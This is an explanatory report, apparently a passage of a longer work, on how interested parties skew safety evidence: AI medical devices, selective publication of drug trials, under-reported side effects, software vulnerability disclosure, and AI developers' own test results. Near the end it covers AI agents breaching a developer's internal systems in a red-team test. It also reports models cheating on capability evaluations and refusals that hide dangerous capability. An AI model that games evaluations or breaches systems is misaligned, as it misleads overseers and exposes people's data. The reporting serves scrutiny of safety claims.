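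Reports on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, show how hard it is to tell whether AI has made a device more dangerous. In the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to a Reuters investigation that Aaj TV published as *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026). Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

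Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. The company is right that a report doesn't prove the cause. The count after the change also covers a longer period, and surgeons may have used the system more often. But a rise from 8 reports to at least 100 is a good reason to ask how many operations surgeons performed with each version, which the FDA's database doesn't show.

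Some failures of AI devices can't appear in any individual report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients when only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error shows only when someone compares all the predictions with the outcomes, which the reporting rule doesn't require manufacturers to do. Doctors who find a tool useless may also stop using it without telling anyone.

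Recalls also indicate how much the reports miss. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them. For 22 of those, about half, the researchers found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice on the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. They searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed reports filed under other names.

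The FDA may soon rely more heavily on reports made after a product goes on sale. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a September notice on exempting some radiology software, including programs that help detect disease, from premarket notification. Manufacturers use this filing to show the FDA that a new device is comparable to one already on sale. In August, the agency asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI.

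## How have drug companies' results and side-effect reports been skewed?

Drug companies test new drugs in clinical trials and, once the drugs are on sale, collect reports of side effects from doctors and patients. A trial has a known number of participants and usually a comparison group, but the company can influence which results reach the journals doctors read. Side-effect reports lack both a comparison group and a count of the people who took the drug, and most harms go unreported.

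### Antidepressant trials at the FDA and in the journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support its application. It states in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it submits the results of that analysis with the raw data, which FDA statisticians use to check the results. The FDA therefore knows how many of these trials took place and which outcome each one was supposed to measure, while journal readers often know neither.

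Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, checked journal articles against the FDA's files. They looked for an article on each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they needed paper copies of FDA reviews, which colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

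| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgement | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Most of the questionable trials showed no clear benefit on the main outcome but did on several lesser ones. The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. A doctor who read every published article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%.

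Unpublished trials explain only part of that gap. If every article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have looked positive. Eleven articles presented an unsuccessful trial as a success, which raised the share to 94%. Nine of them left out the disappointing main result, and two gave it less prominence than a better one.

The drugs' apparent benefit grew in the same two ways. Researchers often measure benefit as an effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size in the FDA's data was 0.31 across all the trials and 0.37 across those that reached a journal. When Turner and colleagues used the journals' own figures, the average was 0.41, 32% higher than the FDA's 0.31. The increase ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

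Every drug still did better than placebo when the researchers pooled its trials, so the published results exaggerated a real benefit. The comparison can't show whether companies never submitted the unsuccessful trials or journal editors rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of their 30 trials, 15 were positive, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Seven of the other 15 (47%) appeared with their unsuccessful results plainly stated, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the 2022 paper's count. Six never appeared, including five trials of vilazodone. The last two appeared only in a joint article that pooled their data and changed the method of handling patients who dropped out. It reported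 a statistically significant benefit, which the original method would not have produced.

Inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved. The improvement followed new rules on registering trials in advance, but antidepressant makers had also faced lawsuits and public criticism, which alone might have changed their behaviour. Both studies measured how well the drugs worked, so they don't show whether companies also became more open about side effects.

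### What checks of method miss

Similar patterns appear well beyond antidepressants. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable efficacy results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

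Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The review was more cautious, rating its evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy results and low for conclusions. It had only four papers on harms, and its estimate from them was compatible with sponsored studies being between a third less likely and almost three times as likely to report favourable results as other studies.

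Lundh and colleagues also compared the studies on standard quality checks, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly and followed them to the end. Sponsored studies did no worse on these checks and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who is receiving which treatment. An auditor who looked only at method would have had no reason to discount the sponsored studies' results.

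A company can run a flawless trial and still favor its own drug by comparing it with a weak competitor. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own products or a different dose of the same drug, so few of them could have shown that a rival's product was better. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes a study of trials that used unequal doses. In most of those trials, the sponsor's drug had the higher dose. An auditor who examines one published trial at a time also cannot see the unpublished ones.

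Another possible explanation is that companies put their money into the drugs most likely to succeed. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if everybody reported everything. The Cochrane figures can't rule this out, because the sponsored and independent studies often tested different drugs.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12. It came out ahead in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs in the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker was the sponsor.

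Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs and choose weaker comparison drugs, but neither practice can explain the 49%, since the comparison holds the drugs fixed. Differences in dose, trial length and type of patient didn't explain it either. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data, most of the sponsor's advantage disappeared, which suggests that selective publication is the main cause. Sponsors may still have designed their trials to favor their drugs in ways the data didn't record.

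### Three missing heart attacks

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller meant to cause less stomach damage than older drugs. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* estimates that more than 80 million people took it between 1999 and 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. An early sign of this danger came from Merck's VIGOR trial, which compared rofecoxib with another painkiller, naproxen, in over 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000.

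Five years later the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, announced that the article had left out three heart attacks, all among patients taking rofecoxib. They published the figures with and without the missing cases:

| Patients | Heart attacks on rofecoxib | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as in the article | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
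| All, with the missing cases | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| No medical need for aspirin, as in the article | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| No medical need for aspirin, with the missing cases | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

All three missing cases were in patients who had no medical need for aspirin, which doctors prescribe to people at high risk of a heart attack. The article had concluded that the risk differed between these patients and those who did need aspirin. The editors called that conclusion misleading. A Merck memo showed that at least two of the article's authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication.

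Merck replied that the heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date, according to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, gave a fuller defence in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that an independent board had set separate cut-off dates for heart and stomach problems, that researchers mustn't change them afterwards, and that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are "essentially the same". The editors answered that a study of a drug's safety must present all relevant data on risk.

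Fixed cut-off dates are sensible because they prevent researchers from stopping the count when the totals suit them. But the rule applies to the main analysis, and the authors could have followed it and still mentioned the later cases in a sentence. Companies can also choose a convenient moment to publish. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an article on a similar drug, celecoxib, that reported fewer stomach ulcers after six months of treatment. The article's authors already had the full 12-month results, which showed no advantage.

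Schnitzer was right that three more cases barely changed the overall risk. The way the article presented the other 17 probably did more to mislead doctors. It gave percentages instead of numbers of heart attacks, and it described the difference between the groups as a reduction in risk with naproxen. Four heart attacks on naproxen against 17 on rofecoxib could mean that naproxen protects the heart or that rofecoxib damages it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results couldn't show which. The results of a later trial with a placebo group led to rofecoxib's withdrawal. That trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease.

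Regulators and the public could have seen the missing cases as early as February 2001, when the FDA posted them online. The journal's editors learned of them that year but assumed that the authors had heard too late to include them. James Wright, a researcher who pointed out the discrepancy in print in 2002, told CMAJ that the journal should have acted at once. By the time they spoke, Wright and Schnitzer both had interests of their own. Wright was an expert witness for five law firms involved in suits over Vioxx, and Schnitzer was running trials for a company that had just made a deal with Merck.

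The report of another Merck trial of rofecoxib, called Advantage, left out deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* quotes the trial's first author, Jeffrey Lisse, as saying that "the initial paper was written at Merck" and that he had relied on the heart data the company presented to him. An academic can be a paper's first author without having seen all the data.

### Study 329

Outcome switching means planning to judge a trial by one measure, then reporting a different one that gave a better result. It works because researchers who measure enough things will usually get some good results by chance. A useless drug tested on 20 unrelated measures has a 64% chance of showing a statistically significant difference on at least one of them.

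The best-known example is Study 329, in which the company that is now GlaxoSmithKline tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with major depression. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* describes it as an eight-week trial that compared paroxetine with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 patients aged 12 to 18. The trial's plan named two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and paroxetine did no better than placebo on any of them. The 2001 article reporting the trial emphasised other measures on which paroxetine had done better, and concluded that the drug was safe and effective.

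Independent researchers reanalysed the trial in 2015 using the outcomes in its original plan. *Sharing Individual Participant Data* reports that they also obtained the original case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants. The company's data gave some side effects milder labels than the forms justified. "Mood lability", for instance, covered events that the researchers classed as suicidality. They concluded that the trial had shown neither that the drug worked nor that it was safe.

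There is some room to dispute individual suicidality labels, because classifying an event takes judgement and at least one of the researchers, Jon Jureidini, had criticised the 2001 article for years. The efficacy finding is harder to dispute, because the company had chosen the outcomes before the trial began.

Correcting the record has proved much harder than finding the error. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped to prepare a misleading article on the drug's Study 329 trial. The journal attached no warning to the article until 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued its owner and its publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). By then other papers had cited the article 451 times,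 some approvingly. The warning doesn't specify the concerns. A judge has since dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

### From the patient to the regulator

Trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare or slow side effects, so regulators also depend on reports of problems in ordinary use, known as passive surveillance. A patient has to notice a problem and tell a doctor, who has to suspect the drug. In the United States, the doctor can then report it to the FDA or the manufacturer, but doesn't have to. The manufacturer must assess every report it receives. If the event is serious and the drug's label doesn't already mention it, the manufacturer has 15 calendar days to inform the FDA. Other events can wait for a periodic report.

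Most side effects go unreported, so drug companies never learn of them. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reports with the number of side effects found by other means. The median unreported share was 94%. In many of the studies, serious side effects were reported only slightly more often, and the more recent paper on rofecoxib also estimates that over 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

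Multiplying the number of reports can't reliably show how many people a drug has harmed, because the share of side effects that go unreported varies widely between studies. If 94% go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases. But in the middle half of the studies Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so a report could represent anywhere from about 6 cases to 50. A drug with 100 reports might have harmed anywhere from about 600 people to 5,000.

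Doctors have no financial reason to protect a drug's reputation, so a stake in the outcome explains little of this loss. They are busy, and they often can't tell that a drug was responsible. A rare liver failure in a healthy young patient stands out, but a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis doesn't. Passive surveillance is therefore poor at detecting extra cases of common illnesses, which is why it took trials to establish the danger of rofecoxib. Estimates of the total harm vary widely. The estimate in the paper on rofecoxib is a potential 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide, based on 16 extra events per 1,000 patients and 80 million users. That is probably far too high, because it applies the risk from a long trial even to people who took the drug for a few weeks.

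The manufacturer's stake matters more once it has received a report. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports that companies had to send to the FDA within 15 days. About 10% were late, including some 40,000 that involved a patient's death. Companies were more likely to be late when the patient had died, the opposite of the pattern for medical devices. A death may take longer to investigate, but the rules allow a company to report first and add details later. As with late device reports, the delays alone don't show whether companies held reports back on purpose.

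Companies sometimes receive reports that don't reach their safety staff. In June 2012 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 such reports at the Swiss company Roche. The reports came from Roche's support programme for American patients, and some dated back to 1997. Nobody had assessed whether they described side effects, although 15,161 recorded a patient's death.

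Roche sells many cancer drugs, and cancer patients often die of the disease, so the number of deaths doesn't show how much harm the drugs did. In 2013 the EMA concluded that the neglected reports didn't change its view of the benefits and risks of Roche's medicines, but Roche couldn't have known that in advance. Its staff were in regular contact with thousands of seriously ill patients, and for 15 years the company didn't treat what the staff heard as safety data.

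### Reports that follow publicity and lawsuits

The number of side-effect reports can also rise even when a drug has not become more dangerous. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline changed the inactive ingredients in the thyroid tablets it sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient the same. According to *Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009), the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from the tablets in the previous 30 years, and it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. Reporting was heaviest in the areas with the most intense news coverage.

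Lawsuits also skew side-effect reports. Lawyers look for clients who took a particular drug and suffered a particular injury, and each claim can produce a report. Merck faced about 9,200 suits over Vioxx by the end of 2005, more than a year after it had stopped selling the drug. Goodman and Nordin (2006) studied the US system for reporting vaccine side effects and found a growing number of reports connected with litigation, concentrated among those alleging autism and similar conditions.

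Reports prompted by lawyers' advertising can mislead regulators who look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports mention heart attacks, and this 2% share is normal for drugs of its type. If the advertising brings in another 180 reports of heart attacks, the share rises to 17%, though no more patients have had heart attacks than before. The extra reports also make other side effects harder to detect by reducing their share. One that made up 4% of the original reports now makes up 3.4%.

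When more than nine in ten side effects go unreported, a news story may prompt doctors and patients to report real cases they would otherwise have ignored. Analysts can get some idea of whether this is happening by checking who sent each report and when the injury occurred. If most of the injuries happened years before the publicity and the reports came from law firms, the rise in reports is weak evidence of a new danger, though it may still reveal an old one that doctors missed.

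## Who decides whether a software flaw is reported, and how serious it is?

Drug companies mostly hear about side effects from doctors and patients, who rarely profit from reporting them, whereas software companies often hear about vulnerabilities from people who search for them, some for money. The software company, or vendor, then strongly influences whether a flaw enters the public record and how serious it looks there. Both the finder and the vendor can therefore have a stake in the same report.

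### From the finder to the public record

Someone who finds a software flaw can settle the matter privately with the vendor, and the public may never hear of it. The finder can also publish the flaw at once, which puts pressure on vendors that ignore reports but leaves users exposed until a fix exists. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) describes coordinated disclosure as the usual practice today. The finder reports the flaw, often through an intermediary such as a national computer security team, and everyone involved keeps it secret for a fixed period, called an embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives vendors 90 days.

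*The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) describes what happens after someone reports a flaw. Large vendors such as Microsoft and Siemens have teams that assess each report, arrange the fix and write the public notice. The flaw gets a number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, so everyone can refer to it the same way. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs, can then add details such as the affected products and a severity score.

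The CVE programme authorises other organisations, called CVE numbering authorities, to issue the numbers that identify software flaws. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that there were 458 of them by mid-2025. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. If someone reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft decides whether it gets a number, writes the description and can supply the severity score.

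### Flaws that stay out of the record

A security flaw can cost a vendor money as soon as it becomes public. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a vulnerability in its product.

A vendor that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products can decide that a report describes an ordinary bug and refuse to give it a number. The vendor is often right, because many reports are mistaken, and a finder who disagrees can appeal within the CVE programme. But a vendor's general policy can keep far more flaws off the CVE list than individual refusals do. Until June 2024, Microsoft generally issued no CVE number for a flaw in its cloud services if customers didn't have to do anything about it. It then began issuing and publishing CVE numbers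 for the critical ones.

A flaw without a CVE number is also missing from other lists. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and a flaw needs a CVE number to be included. Companies that use the catalogue to decide what to fix first won't see exploited flaws that lack a number.

When vendors find a flaw themselves, they can also fix it in a routine update without mentioning it, which is known as silent patching. This doesn't harm customers who install every update immediately. But many large organisations test updates for weeks before installing them, and they can't tell that this one is urgent. Silent patching also makes a vendor's record look better than that of a competitor that announces every flaw.

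Vendors can reply that announcements also help attackers, and some evidence supports this. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks rose sharply after a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. That is a good reason to wait a few weeks before publishing the details, but not to withhold them forever.

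Bug bounty programmes give vendors another way to control publication. They offer money and some legal protection to people who report flaws, who usually agree in return not to publish without the vendor's permission. If the vendor rejects a report or leaves the flaw unfixed for a year, the finder can publish only by giving up the payment and perhaps the legal protection. Outside researchers who test AI models also face this problem.

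### Vendors' severity scores and independent ones

Most vendors and databases rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A scorer answers eight questions about a flaw, such as how difficult an attack would be and whether it would require the victim to do something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Companies with thousands of unpatched flaws often fix the highest-scoring ones first, so a vendor that scores a flaw too low may delay its repair.

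Zhang and colleagues compared the answers for 44,180 flaws that both a numbering authority and the NVD had scored. For 194 of the 266 numbering authorities (73%), the median flaw had at least one answer that differed from the NVD's. The odds that a vendor disagreed with the NVD were 1.9 times those for other numbering authorities, and 4.2 times on the question of how difficult an attack would be.

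If vendors play down their own flaws, their scores should be lower than the NVD's. Zhang and colleagues' equation puts vendors that disagreed with the NVD roughly 0.3 points below it, because the equation starts at about −1.5 points and adds 1.2 for a vendor. The study says these vendors tended to score flaws 1.2 points higher than the NVD, but that figure compares them with other numbering authorities, most of which scored well below the NVD. The 0.3-point gap is small, and the equation explains only 12% of the variation in the differences.

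Security research organisations gave flaws even lower scores than vendors did, although they might be expected to exaggerate what they find. The NVD's practices probably explain part of the gap with its scores. Its analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may assume the worst when a description leaves out key information, which raises the NVD's scores. A vendor may also know of a safeguard that makes its product harder to attack. The averages therefore don't show that vendors widely underrate flaws, although they could conceal individual cases.

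Scorers are also inconsistent when they have no obvious motive. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws in which the description, type of flaw and affected product were all the same. Microsoft was inconsistent within 75 of these groups, and the NVD within 62. The researchers also asked two analysts to score a flaw in runC, a tool that runs programs in isolation from one another, after the analysts had reproduced the attack. The analysts disagreed with the NVD and three vendors about how much access an attacker would need beforehand.

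Vendors are sometimes right to dispute an independent score. In 2023 someone obtained a CVE number for an old bug in curl, a free program that many other products use to transfer data. The bug could make curl wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. The NVD scored it 9.8 out of 10, then cut the score to 3.3 after Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected publicly. The curl project later became a numbering authority itself, partly to block reports like this one, though a less scrupulous vendor could use the same power to block reports of real flaws.

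Independent scores are becoming rarer. NIST (2026) reported that submissions to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST staff added details to the records of nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there", NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

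Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized flaws that attackers are known to exploit and those in critical software or software the federal government uses. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one, though anyone can request a score by email. For many flaws, the vendor's score will be the only one in the database.

This will also make disagreements harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of numbering authorities whose median flaw had a disputed answer fell from 48% to 16% after January 2025. But these percentages count the NVD as agreeing whenever it gave no score of its own, and the NVD had been backlogged since early 2024, so some of the apparent improvement may come from missing scores.

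### Whether publication speeds up patches

Customers suffer most of the harm from an unpatched flaw, so a vendor has less reason to fix it quickly than customers would like. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Hao, 2008) uses a model to show that a vendor will typically patch later than is best for society. A public body that sets the embargo on disclosing a flaw can make the vendor work faster by shortening the embargo.

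*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. It used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosure. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that keep their code secret.

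The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, reports as its main result that publishing a flaw makes a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch for a secret flaw, it would take about 69 days to reach an even chance that the patch was out. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

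Publication may not have caused the whole difference, because nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. Finders may have published sooner when attacks had already begun, and vendors would have hurried in those cases anyway. The records are also old. They cover 2001 to 2003, according to Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), and bug bounties and fixed embargoes have since become common. Publication probably still speeds up patches, but the time saved today might be much more or much less than 29 days.

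### What finders gain

Bounties and the hope of selling security products give finders reasons to exaggerate, and researchers also build careers on the CVE numbers they collect.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that bounties were affecting severity scores, and suggested that finders might stress certain kinds of damage to qualify for a reward. Bounty platforms had 5.3 times the odds of other numbering authorities of disagreeing with the NVD about whether a flaw could put a system out of service, and 2.2 times the odds of disagreeing about whether it could let an attacker alter data. But these odds don't show who gave the higher rating. In cases of disagreement, the platforms' overall scores weren't significantly higher than those of other numbering authorities. The data also covered only four platforms.

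The evidence that bounties attract worthless reports is stronger. The curl project began paying for vulnerabilities in 2019. Stenberg wrote in January 2026 that more than 15% of the reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but that fewer than 5% did in 2025, when people were sending in unchecked, AI-written reports. For each real vulnerability, curl's small security team went from reading fewer than seven reports on average to reading more than 20.

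The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. This gave people less reason to send worthless reports, but also less reason to look for real flaws. AI can help find real flaws too. In 2025, curl's developers made dozens of fixes after a researcher sent them a list of problems that AI tools had found. The number of reports curl received was a poor measure of its safety because it mostly reflected how easy reports had become to write.

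### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into internal systems at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. The agents got in through other companies' business software. In a draft report, Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

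Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It denied that the researchers had reached its source code, its model weights (a model's trained parameters) or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and failing to disclose all of its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

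Both companies have a lot to gain from being believed. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so breaking into a famous AI developer is good advertising. Cathedral was only months old, but investors had valued it at $1.4 billion and at least three federal agencies had hired it, according to Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data and governments to believe it can protect its models.

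The 12-hour figure appeared in headlines such as *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts could be true if Cathedral counted only the time it spent on the business software. But someone judging how well Anthropic resists attack needs to know about the failed attempts, just as a doctor needs to know about a drug's unpublished trials.

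Anthropic's account is selective too. A spokesperson said the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, which leaves open how much the monitoring missed.

Each company's account is most credible where it doesn't help that company. Anthropic had no reason to confirm a break-in that hadn't happened. Cathedral had a strong incentive to mention model weights if its agents had reached them, but reports of what it listed don't include them.

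凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, includes the opinion of Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His opinion supports Cathedral's main finding, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke the programme's rules or disclosed everything it did. Outsiders would need Cathedral's and Anthropic's activity logs to check.

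### The EU's reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes some of these decisions away from vendors. Since September 2026, makers of hardware and software that can connect to a network have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first notice within 24 hours of learning about it, an update within 72 hours, and a final report within two weeks after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and vendors must also tell affected users. The Act doesn't cover medical devices or motor vehicles, and it generally excludes cloud services.

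A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious attacker has used it. Ruohonen and Timmers ask whose evidence this means, and warn that vendors may underreport if they alone decide. A vendor is unlikely to find such evidence if it doesn't look for signs of attack. But a vendor that doesn't report an exploited flaw takes a risk, because public authorities have their own ways of detecting attacks and can inspect companies' compliance.

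National teams normally pass reports on to their counterparts in other EU countries, but they can delay this in exceptional circumstances if the vendor asks. Ruohonen and Timmers think the conditions are so loose that most cases could qualify.

A flaw that a researcher finds through good-faith testing doesn't count as actively exploited, so the vendor has no duty to report it under this rule. The same is true of a flaw that the vendor finds and silently patches before any known attack. From December 2027, another part of the Act will require vendors to publish information about the flaws they have fixed, including how severe they were. Vendors may delay publication in justified cases until users have had a chance to install the fix, and in most cases they will still judge the severity themselves.

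## How far can AI developers' own test results be trusted?

In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for its o3 model gave a score of 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as for an earlier model, o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models itself and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.

Both sets of figures can be correct. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, while SecureBio asked the models to pick every right answer, which is much harder. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version, which would have hidden o3's improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI didn't ignore an established standard. But a reader of the card would have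 concluded that the new model knew no more about handling viruses than the old one.

### The choices behind a score

Because a developer wants high scores for usefulness and low scores for danger, different choices suit it in each kind of test.

| Choice | To make a model look more useful | To make a model look less dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Report the tests it does best on | Use a test that can't show an improvement |
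| Version of the model | One tuned for the test | One that refuses dangerous questions |
| Elicitation | The best tools and prompts, and plenty of time | A plain prompt and no tools |
| Attempts | The best of many | One try at each task |
| Comparison | A weaker rival | An earlier model instead of human experts |
| Omissions | Tests that a rival won | Tests with alarming results |
| Timing | Launch day, when buyers are deciding | Weeks after launch |

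Testers can easily underestimate how dangerous a model is if it refuses some of their tasks. A model that could complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses to attempt half of them will score about 30%, and someone who later finds a way round the refusals will get the full 60%. OpenAI says evaluation reports should explain how testers checked for refusals that hide what a model can do.

A model can also score too high by exploiting a flaw in the test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A developer that doesn't look for cheating could overstate both its model's usefulness and its danger.

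The number of attempts can matter as much as the model's ability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of tries, it will score about 10% on a test that allows one try per task. A criminal who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent.

Results also depend on who does the testing. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people tried to get past AI models' safeguards in a public contest, and only 1,179 of them (26%) ever succeeded. A developer that hired three of these people at random would have had about a 40% chance of hiring nobody who succeeded.

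Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It compared the model's chemistry and biology test scores with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the new model was somewhat better but not whether it was good enough to cause concern. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder version of the test.

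Outsiders have much more trouble spotting omissions, because they don't know which tests a developer ran. Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release, and outsiders can't tell from a report's publication date whether its authors had time to think about the results.

### Picking the best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model that leads another by 20 points should win about 53% of their contests.

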